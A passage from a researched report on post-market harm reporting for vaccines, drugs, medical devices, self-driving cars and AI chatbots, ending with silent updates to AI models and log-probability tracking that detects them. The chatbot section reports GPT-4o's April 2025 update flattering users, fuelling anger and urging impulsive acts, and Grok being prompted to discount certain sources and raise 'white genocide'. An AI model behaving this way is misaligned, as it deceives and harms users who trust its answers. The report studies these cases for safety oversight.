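These averages cover everyone aged 16 or older, but the risk was higher in young men. In a Danish study of males aged 12 to 39, the rate of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) within 28 days of a second dose was 18 per million for Pfizer and 94 per million for Moderna. *Myocarditis or Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination*, which cites that study, reports that analyses of the Datalink also found a higher risk with Moderna than with Pfizer. The risk was highest in the week after the second dose.

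In British Columbia, researchers compared observed cases of myocarditis with background rates and found an excess after second doses, especially in young men who had received Moderna. They then compared Moderna with Pfizer directly and found that the odds of myocarditis were 2.8 times as high with Moderna (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.6). A raw count of reports could not have justified recommending Pfizer for younger people, but according to *Cohort profile*, this comparison supported the decision to do so.

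*Disentangling a Thorny Issue* shows how misleading a comparison can be when the numbers come from different sources. It compares 0.38 cases of myocarditis per 100,000 vaccinated people, based on voluntary reports, with 1,000 to 4,000 per 100,000 infected people. The English study found 4 extra cases per 100,000 after a positive test. Different definitions of myocarditis and different groups of patients may account for much of the gap. Taken literally, the first comparison implies that the risk of myocarditis is thousands of times as high after infection as after vaccination, whereas in the English data it was four times as high after infection as after a second Moderna dose.

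### Alarms that did not hold up

Both kinds of surveillance also raised false alarms. The first reports about AstraZeneca's vaccine included many ordinary blood clots, and several European countries suspended the vaccine in March 2021. The European Medicines Agency then concluded that clots overall were no more common than expected. The same reports also included cases of clots with low platelets, which turned out to be a real risk of the vaccine.

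In July 2021 FDA announced that its checks of Medicare records, which cover Americans aged 65 and over, had found four possible problems after Pfizer's vaccine: heart attacks, clots in the lungs and two disorders of blood clotting. After a more careful analysis, only clots in the lungs still met the statistical threshold, and FDA had not established that the vaccine caused them.

The Datalink's weekly checks produced a similar alarm in January 2023 for strokes in people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated booster. Medicare and veterans' health records did not show the same increase. Having several databases helped because a mistake in one system's background rate is unlikely to occur in all the others.

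Sentinel has also begun to search for harms that nobody specified in advance, using the tree-based method that vaccine researchers tried on batches. By the end of 2024, these searches had led to two formal investigations of drugs. FDA closed both at an early stage because the evidence did not justify going further.

### What the records leave out

FDA considered Sentinel for 330 safety questions between 2016 and 2021, each about one product and one possible harm. It judged the system unable to answer 197 of them, or 60%, and recorded another 134 such judgements from 2022 to 2024. Difficult drug safety questions are more likely to be included in these counts, because FDA generally records its reasons when it is about to order a company to do a study instead of using Sentinel.

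The main problem is missing detail, not too few patients. Of the questions that Sentinel could not answer from 2022 to 2024, excluding those about harm in pregnancy, 60 needed information that claims don't include, such as laboratory results. For 43, diagnosis codes could not identify the condition or some other clinical detail well enough. Only three failed because too few people had taken the drug. A question could fail for more than one reason.

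According to *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk* (2023), the system failed most often on harm to pregnancies and unborn children, followed by cancers and deaths. Cancers can take longer to appear than most patients stay with one insurer, and claims often omit the cause of a death outside hospital. Sentinel was best at studying blood clots, which insurers' codes identify reliably. It misses medicines that people buy without a prescription and mild harms that never lead to a doctor's appointment.

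By 2021, FDA had finished 54 of the 133 questions it had taken to Sentinel. The most common result was a decision to take no action, which can be useful if it shows that a suspected harm is not real. Twelve questions contributed to changes in prescribing information. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After the US Food and Drug* (2026) found no overall difference in how soon drugs faced their first safety action before and after the law, but among drugs that faced one within five years of approval, it came sooner after the law. There is little evidence on how accurate active surveillance systems are. *Active surveillance for the safety and effectiveness of health products for COVID-19* found no formal assessment of reliability for any of the 13 systems it examined.

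Most of Sentinel's partners update their data every three to twelve months, although a smaller group formed during the pandemic updates its data every one or two months. This delay is tolerable for a drug that stays the same for decades. DeepSeek's alias moved to a new release about every two months, so a system like Sentinel could receive no data on one version until after the next version had been replaced.

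Claims also seldom show which manufacturing lot a drug came from. An American pharmacy claim includes a code that identifies the company, product, strength and pack size, but not the lot. If one lot is contaminated, an analyst can see that harm has risen among people who received the drug in a certain month, but cannot separate those who received the contaminated lot from those who received other lots.

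Sentinel uses insurance claims to identify who took a drug. Chatbot use does not generate claims, so the same records could show an overdose or a suicide attempt but not whether the patient had been using a chatbot. An AI provider's logs contain the conversations but usually not what happened to the user afterwards.

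## 1984 to 2026: medical software and cars that are updated after sale

Manufacturers can replace the software in heart monitors and cars without taking the products back, so these products change much as chatbots do. US regulators require the manufacturers to report harms, and have had to decide how a report should identify the software and whether a fix counts as a recall.

### Reports about medical devices

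FDA has required device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions since December 1984. Hospitals had no such duty at first. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to FDA, and that serious problems were the least likely to be reported. A 1990 law required hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

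*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the current rules. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if a recurrence would probably kill or seriously injure someone. If a monitor fails to alert a nurse to a dangerous heart rhythm, the manufacturer must report the failure even if the patient was unharmed. Device reports therefore include some near misses, which drug reports mostly leave out. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent substantial harm to the public.

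The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers send more than 95% of them, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says over 1.2 million adverse event reports missed the deadline. The trade publication MedTech Dive breaks down the same research, which covered about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The 1.2 million figure seems to include that last group, so only about 600,000 reports were demonstrably late. About 400,000 of those took more than six months. If a company updates its software every month,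 a report that late describes a version from several releases ago.

### Reports that the public could not see

For about two decades, FDA also let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. The public could not see these "alternative summary reports". They covered more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for problems with a device could have found few reports and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

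FDA ended the programme in 2019, but summary reporting continued under exemptions that the agency did not disclose. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study of these later summaries. In 38% of them, the manufacturer selected "insufficient information" as the device problem. 11% of the summaries wrongly stated that they contained a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

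*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers could group certain malfunctions in summary reports for 552 of 903 AI devices. A summary report can combine malfunctions from before and after an update, which makes it hard to tell whether the update helped.

MAUDE is moving into the merged database that FDA launched in March 2026. Until then, FDA had handled about six million reports a year in seven separate databases. It planned to add device reports by the end of May and to publish all reports in real time instead of quarterly. In July, FDA still described the merger as under way, and on 20 October it was still updating its separate public feed of device data. Faster publication makes the reports more useful, but they will still lack any details that the reporter left out.

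### A number for each device and each version

In 2013 FDA required most devices to carry a unique device identifier, phasing in the rule over several years. The identifier has a fixed part, called the device identifier, that identifies the company and model, and a production part that can include a lot number, serial number, manufacturing date or expiry date. Drug reports usually lack this kind of detail, as the search for faulty lots of biological medicines showed.

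For downloaded software, the production part of the identifier must include the version number. The program must show the whole identifier when it starts or in a menu, such as an "About" screen, so a nurse reporting a problem can read it.

Suppose a company sells an app that calculates insulin doses, and version 4.2 corrects a rounding error in version 4.1. The company would normally keep the fixed part of the app's identifier and change only the production part. A report therefore needs both parts to show which version the patient used. A larger change requires a new fixed part if it creates a new "version or model", but the company sets the limits of what counts as the same model.

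The identifier is useful only if adverse event reports include it. Madris Tomes, a former FDA analyst, urged the agency to require it on every report and to stop redacting it, according to RAPS. She also wanted doctors to report directly to FDA rather than to the manufacturer first.

Even a complete identifier describes only one product. A program that reads heart scans may depend on a scanner from one company and image storage from another, and an update to either can change the program's results. Recent proposals would give AI models a comparable identifier, which raises the same question of how much of the system it should cover.

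### What reports about AI devices contain

FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries by the time of *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In nearly a quarter of them, FDA regulates the AI as part of a scanner or other imaging system, where it typically does jobs such as reducing image noise.

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. Two products, bioMérieux's laboratory machine for identifying microbes and DarioHealth's home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. According to the paper, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI, but its own table doesn't support the higher figure. The four largest product categories contain 776 reports (82%), so four devices cannot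 account for more than that. The reports are clearly concentrated, but it is doubtful that they are more concentrated than reports about devices without AI.

Babic and colleagues point out that the two companies may be more diligent about reporting than others. DarioHealth blamed many of its reports on users, one of whom had used expired test strips. A system that relays patients' heart rates to staff had only two reports, but in both cases it had reportedly failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

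Reports about AI devices also left out more information than reports about devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

These gaps may have little to do with AI, because most of the reports were about two products, one of them a consumer product. The missing dates matter most for software, because the date may be the only clue to which version was in use.

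The form's three main event types are malfunction, injury and death. Two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths. In both, a relative had told DarioHealth that a user had died, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. Babic and colleagues consider these reports misclassified, because FDA's device rules cover deaths that the device may have caused. A drug regulator might reasonably have kept both, because drug regulators accept reports of events whether or not the product caused them.

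Other AI failures do not fit the form at all. Suppose a program estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but no single patient's report could show that. Babic and colleagues list two more problems the form can't capture. A program may become less accurate as a hospital's patients change, and it may give very different results to two medically similar patients.

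They suggest that manufacturers report every three months on any large change to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. These reports would give investigators a dated list of changes, like the list of sales dates that helped trace the Eprex illness. A quarterly list would still be too coarse for a product that changes every week.

### How often the algorithm is at fault

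In many reports about AI devices, the fault lies outside the AI. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 184 concerned a single mammography device, 43 (16%) described actual harm, and 4% described near misses. In 23 of the 43 cases of harm, the patient received extra X-rays, often because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it.

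Problems with the data going into the device, such as incomplete images, were the main contributor to 82% of the 266 events. Errors in the algorithm's processing accounted for 25. User mistakes accounted for 18, but 10 of those harmed someone, compared with 33 of the 248 events that began with the device. A report that records only the software version would omit the cause of most of these events.

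Adverse event reports often don't show whether the AI contributed to the event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and classified 108 as potentially related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to decide, so the share related to AI could be as high as about 60%.

### Recalls and routine updates

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) cites the FDA's definition of a recall, which includes correcting a product as well as removing it from the market. A manufacturer can therefore recall a program by sending hospitals a new version.

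Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices from FDA authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. They matched records by company and device name, so they may have missed some. Still, the result suggests that many recalls begin with something other than a public report, perhaps the manufacturer's own tests or a customer's complaint.

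The study also found that manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The evidence for clinical testing is weaker after adjusting for other differences. Devices for which this information was missing then had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, is compatible with no difference.

Other counts of recalls are broadly similar. MedTech Dive reports on research that found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with about 43% of the recalls in the first year after authorisation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software problems, including wrong medicine doses and scans that the software lost or sent to several patients.

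Routine updates are much more common than recalls. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received a new software version. Most of those updates cannot have been recalls, since Ren and colleagues found recalls for only 4.3% of radiology devices. Few updates seem to involve retraining, though. In an earlier count of AI devices in all specialties, fewer than 2% had reported retraining on new data.

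### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers have good reasons to retrain their models. González, Fuchs and colleagues explain in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) that hospitals buy new scanners, patients change and diseases take new forms. A human radiologist can adapt, but a model may fail after a slight change in the images, so a product can become less accurate if its manufacturer leaves the software alone.

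A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to FDA, which discourages frequent improvements. In 2019, FDA proposed a different approach for AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and FDA approves them together with the device. Congress gave FDA explicit authority to do this in 2022. The agency published final guidance in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

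The plan has three parts. The first lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain the program on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the new version finds only 93%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. To make the program find lung cancer as well, the manufacturer has to apply to FDA again.

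This system works well for changes and failures that somebody anticipated. A test set from ten hospitals may not reveal a problem that occurs only at an eleventh, so the manufacturer also needs to watch the program after release. FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to describe how they will monitor performance and inform users of updates. The law lets the agency require notifications if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan, but doesn't make them automatic.

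Outsiders cannot easily check what monitoring a manufacturer has promised. The public summaries for 34 radiology AI devices with such plans describe neither continuous monitoring nor a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital that relies on the summaries does not know when to expect an update or what should prompt one.

### Algorithmovigilance

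In 2021 Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for applying drug safety methods to medical algorithms. Balendran and colleagues worked out what this might involve.

| Practice for drugs | Proposed equivalent for medical AI |
|---|---|
| Reports from patients, clinicians and companies | Reports from the same groups and from the people who operate or develop the AI |
| Drug name, dose and batch number | Software version, hardware, data processing and other connected systems |
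| Periodic safety reviews after approval | Repeated tests at other hospitals and at later dates |
| Stopping a drug and giving it again | Reproducing the error, then removing or changing one component at a time |
| Leaflet listing known side effects by frequency | Document listing known failures by frequency and affected patients |

Software could have an advantage in the fourth row. A doctor may be unable to give a patient a suspect drug again without risking serious harm, but an engineer can safely run the same scan through the same program a hundred times, then switch off the step that sharpens the image and see whether the error disappears. The engineer needs the original scan and the version of the software that the hospital used. This works best for "locked" software, which stays the same until the manufacturer replaces it. Balendran and colleagues note that the FDA has mainly authorised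 locked software.

The comparison is less helpful on frequency. A leaflet can list a side effect as occurring in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients because a trial counted the patients. For most deployed AI devices, nobody publishes the number of uses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that incident reports include this number where possible, as well as the version, the input, the output and what the clinician did next.

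Hospitals can collect some of this themselves. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises British radiology departments to make one person responsible for monitoring, and encourages them to tell the college when they start using a new AI device. A register of which hospitals use each device could show which ones to warn if one finds a fault.

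### Crashes in cars that drive or help to drive

US car regulators addressed exposure and timing more directly. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, drive without human supervision in some conditions. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

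A crash fell under the order if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company did not have to decide whether the system was to blame. This rule resembled the broad definition of an adverse event for drugs, but added a time limit that a computer can check. The 30-second window also covered crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver one second before the collision, which might otherwise not have counted.

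In about the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank manufacturers because it did not know how many miles people drove with each system on, and because Tesla's cars automatically sent the company crash data, while some competitors learned of crashes mainly from customers.

The reporting form has fields for the hardware and software versions of the driving system, which makes it more specific than most drug or device reports. But companies may ask NHTSA to keep the versions confidential, along with the crash description and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla routinely did so in the early years of the order. NHTSA could still see the details, but independent researchers could not compare crashes before and after a Tesla update.

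NHTSA has amended the order three times. The amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It also removed the duty to report minor robotaxi crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, and driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. Analysts comparing crashes before and after the amendment have to apply the same criteria to both periods.

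A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete report. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

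### Is an over-the-air fix a recall?

American law requires a car manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA, tell owners and fix the defect free of charge. Traditionally, owners had to take the car to a garage for the repair. Manufacturers can now send software over the air to a parked car, which raises the question of whether they still have to declare a recall.

The dispute became public in 2021, while NHTSA was investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. In September Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to the company the next month to ask why. It took the position that a company must file a recall notice when it fixes a safety defect, even if the fix is an over-the-air update.

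Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" for such an update "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The word is misleading, since many owners will assume they need to take the car somewhere. Manufacturers could also reasonably worry that every improvement will look like an admission of a defect, which might make them slower to improve their software. But besides arranging a repair, the recall notice describes the defect, identifies the affected vehicles and gives the regulator a fix to check.

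That check proved useful after Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023, using an over-the-air update to make Autopilot better at keeping drivers attentive. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. If Tesla had sent the update without a notice, investigators would have found it harder to establish which crashes came after it.

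It is harder to agree on what counts as a defect. An update that makes a car brake slightly earlier might correct a dangerous fault or just improve a car that was already safe enough. The manufacturer is the first to decide which it is and has most of the data, so NHTSA may learn of a fix only if crashes or complaints draw its attention.

Waymo's recalls show how the system can work when a company does file. In December 2023, two of its robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because their software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move while a tow truck pulled it at an odd angle. Waymo updated its fleet over the following weeks and filed a recall in February 2024, when the cars already had the new software. The notice still put the fault, the number of vehicles and the dates of the fix on the public record.

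## 2023 to 2026: silent updates to AI models, documented and measured

Waymo's recall notice gave the public a date for a software fix. Chatbot providers often publish nothing comparable, so researchers have looked for changes by asking a model the same questions at different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

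All 500 numbers in the original test of GPT-4 were prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". The decline disappeared when they tried composite numbers, so many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable was too simple.

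The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so some decline remained after the correction. The prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step. In March it did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters. In June it mostly replied with only "No", called 98.7% of the numbers composite and scored about as well as chance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that the model's behaviour had changed for certain prompts, and that a slightly different prompt might still bring out the old ability. This possibility matters more for judging the model's capability than for judging harm, because a user who relies on a wrong answer is no better off if another wording would have produced the right one.

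The study is weak evidence of silent updates because OpenAI openly offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the researchers knew they were comparing two different models. *ChatLog* (2023) instead recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions asked every day and every month. Chen and colleagues describe the shifts it found as small, mostly below 5%. The companies themselves provide better evidence that a system can change while its name stays the same.

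### OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained one. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update changed the model's weights. During training, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

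Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later said that releasing the model was the wrong decision.

OpenAI watched usage and user feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the old model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had therefore referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a changed prompt, and the old model again. A harmful answer from Monday could have come from either of the last two.

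OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected users to notice little difference, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024.

User ratings were a poor safeguard here because people often like being agreed with. Voluntary reports have the same weakness. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medicine, they may be delighted with the conversation and not think to complain.

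### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

Three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude, not a new model, lowered the quality of its answers in the late summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software chose lower-quality responses too often. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September.

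According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were affected at least once.

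A fault like this is hard to reproduce. If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, an engineer who sends 100 independent test requests has a 45% chance of never reaching one. Sticky routing makes the fault even harder to reproduce, because all 100 requests might go to the same correct server.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users' complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about a month after the first fault began, and published its explanation on 17 September. The company admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice the bugs and said detailed user reports had helped isolate them.

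The faults also reached the API, so a developer who had chosen a fixed snapshot of Sonnet 4 could still have received worse answers. A snapshot identifier identifies the weights in use, but doesn't show whether the servers are running them properly. Until Anthropic published the dates, the faults also fitted Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update, which doesn't require the change to be deliberate.

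### Grok's system prompts, 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok changed because somebody altered its system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three such incidents on the social network X in 2025. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

In February, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that xAI reversed the change as soon as users began to point it out. In May, Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed this too and that the problem ended within a few hours.

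In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI blamed the May incident on a prompt change that bypassed its normal review, along with any tests that review included. The company promised stricter controls, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine every change. A public history of prompts would help investigators date changes, but only if the published prompt is the one in use. An employee who evades the review might not update the public copy either.

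The fast diagnosis probably owes a lot to how strange the answers were, as with the clotting syndrome after COVID-19 vaccines.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three small, overlapping changes in the tool around the model. The API was unaffected.

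On 4 March the company shortened the model's default reasoning time because long waits made the program look frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, so Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions and repeated itself. On 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

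The table shows what someone using one model, Opus 4.6, would have had during those weeks.

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Less reasoning by default |
| 26 March to 7 April | Less reasoning by default, and the deletion bug in resumed sessions |
| 7 to 10 April | The deletion bug in resumed sessions |
| 10 to 16 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits in the system prompt |

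In testing before release, Anthropic saw a drawback only in the first change, and it judged the slight loss of intelligence worth the shorter waits. It told users about that change in a message inside the program, so the change was not really silent. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. The length limits passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

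Users complained through the program's feedback command and in public posts. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The company says the early complaints were hard to tell from the usual feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem at first. Two unrelated internal experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards they had two Anthropic models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

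A complaint that named only "Opus 4.6" would have done little to distinguish these periods. The Claude Code version number would have helped more, since version 2.1.101 included the fix for the deletion bug.

### What providers tell outsiders

These four cases are known because users noticed a problem and the company then explained it. They can't show how many changes nobody noticed, or how many complaints never got an explanation. Abraham and Bucknall instead checked what information providers publish. Their Silent Updates Scorecard applies 29 questions to nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

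| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Public list of changes or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of identifiers that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| List showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match the model they are using to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
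| Disclosure of the exact snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row, which leaves out two companies without a comparable chatbot, is the most serious result for harm reporting. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice cannot report a snapshot identifier that the company doesn't show, whereas a patient can often find a medicine's batch number on the box.

It can be hard to tell whether a published safety evaluation applies to the model in use. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, covers systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not say which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem, because it names the snapshot it evaluated. But customers still have to trust the company that its servers are running that snapshot with the same prompt and filters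 used in the evaluation.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who serves it. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's API doesn't have. Running a model at lower numerical precision saves memory but can alter its answers, and of seven hosting companies, only Together AI published the precision it uses for each model.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the providers independently, so the rate of agreement between raters is unknown. Some totals could change with a different rater. The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of a particular version. The totals of zero are more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* also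 reviewed the public documents of 13 developers and hosting companies and found none that connected a published safety evaluation to the system in service.

A low score means that outsiders can't check whether a company changes its models secretly, not that it does so. Outsiders may also lack permission to check, because six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or prohibit competitive uses so broadly that the ban could cover benchmarking.

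### Log-probability tracking

Outsiders can test a model repeatedly, but this gets expensive. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method that uses the probabilities a model assigns as it generates an answer.

A model draws each token, a word or piece of a word, from a list of candidates weighted by probability. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities on that list. For example, a log probability of −0.50 corresponds to 61%, and −0.80 to 45%. These numbers reveal much more about the model than the chosen token does, because a small change to the model can shift the probabilities without changing the most likely token.

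The test works as follows.

1. Send the single letter "x" to the model, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates.
2. Repeat this many times. The numbers fluctuate slightly even when the provider has changed nothing.
3. Do the same at a later date, and average each candidate's log probability within each of the two periods. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
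4. Calculate how far each candidate's average moved, ignoring the direction, and take the mean of those distances.

In symbols, with *n* candidates and averages *a* for the earlier period and *b* for the later one:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here is an invented example with three candidates.

| Candidate token | Earlier average | Later average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
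| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.80 | 0.30 |
| "It" | −1.60 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| "X" | −2.90 | −2.80 | 0.10 |

S is 0.60 / 3, or 0.20. The analyst uses a permutation test to judge whether ordinary fluctuation could explain this value. A computer pools the replies from both periods, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, calculates S again, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If the model did not change, a reply's date should make no difference, and the real split should look like the random ones. If only 3 of the 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and a change is likely.

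Chauvin and colleagues tried log-probability tracking on 290 altered copies of five small models. It could detect even one step of fine-tuning, a small round of extra training on a single example. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 overall, compared with 0.88 for a test based on algebra questions and 0.67 for a comparison of longer written answers. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so log-probability tracking is not clearly better than the algebra test overall. But at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with log-probability tracking and $332 with the algebra test.

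### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. They used a stricter rule than the permutation test, requiring S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average at that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The stricter rule made false alarms less likely, but it probably also missed many smaller changes.

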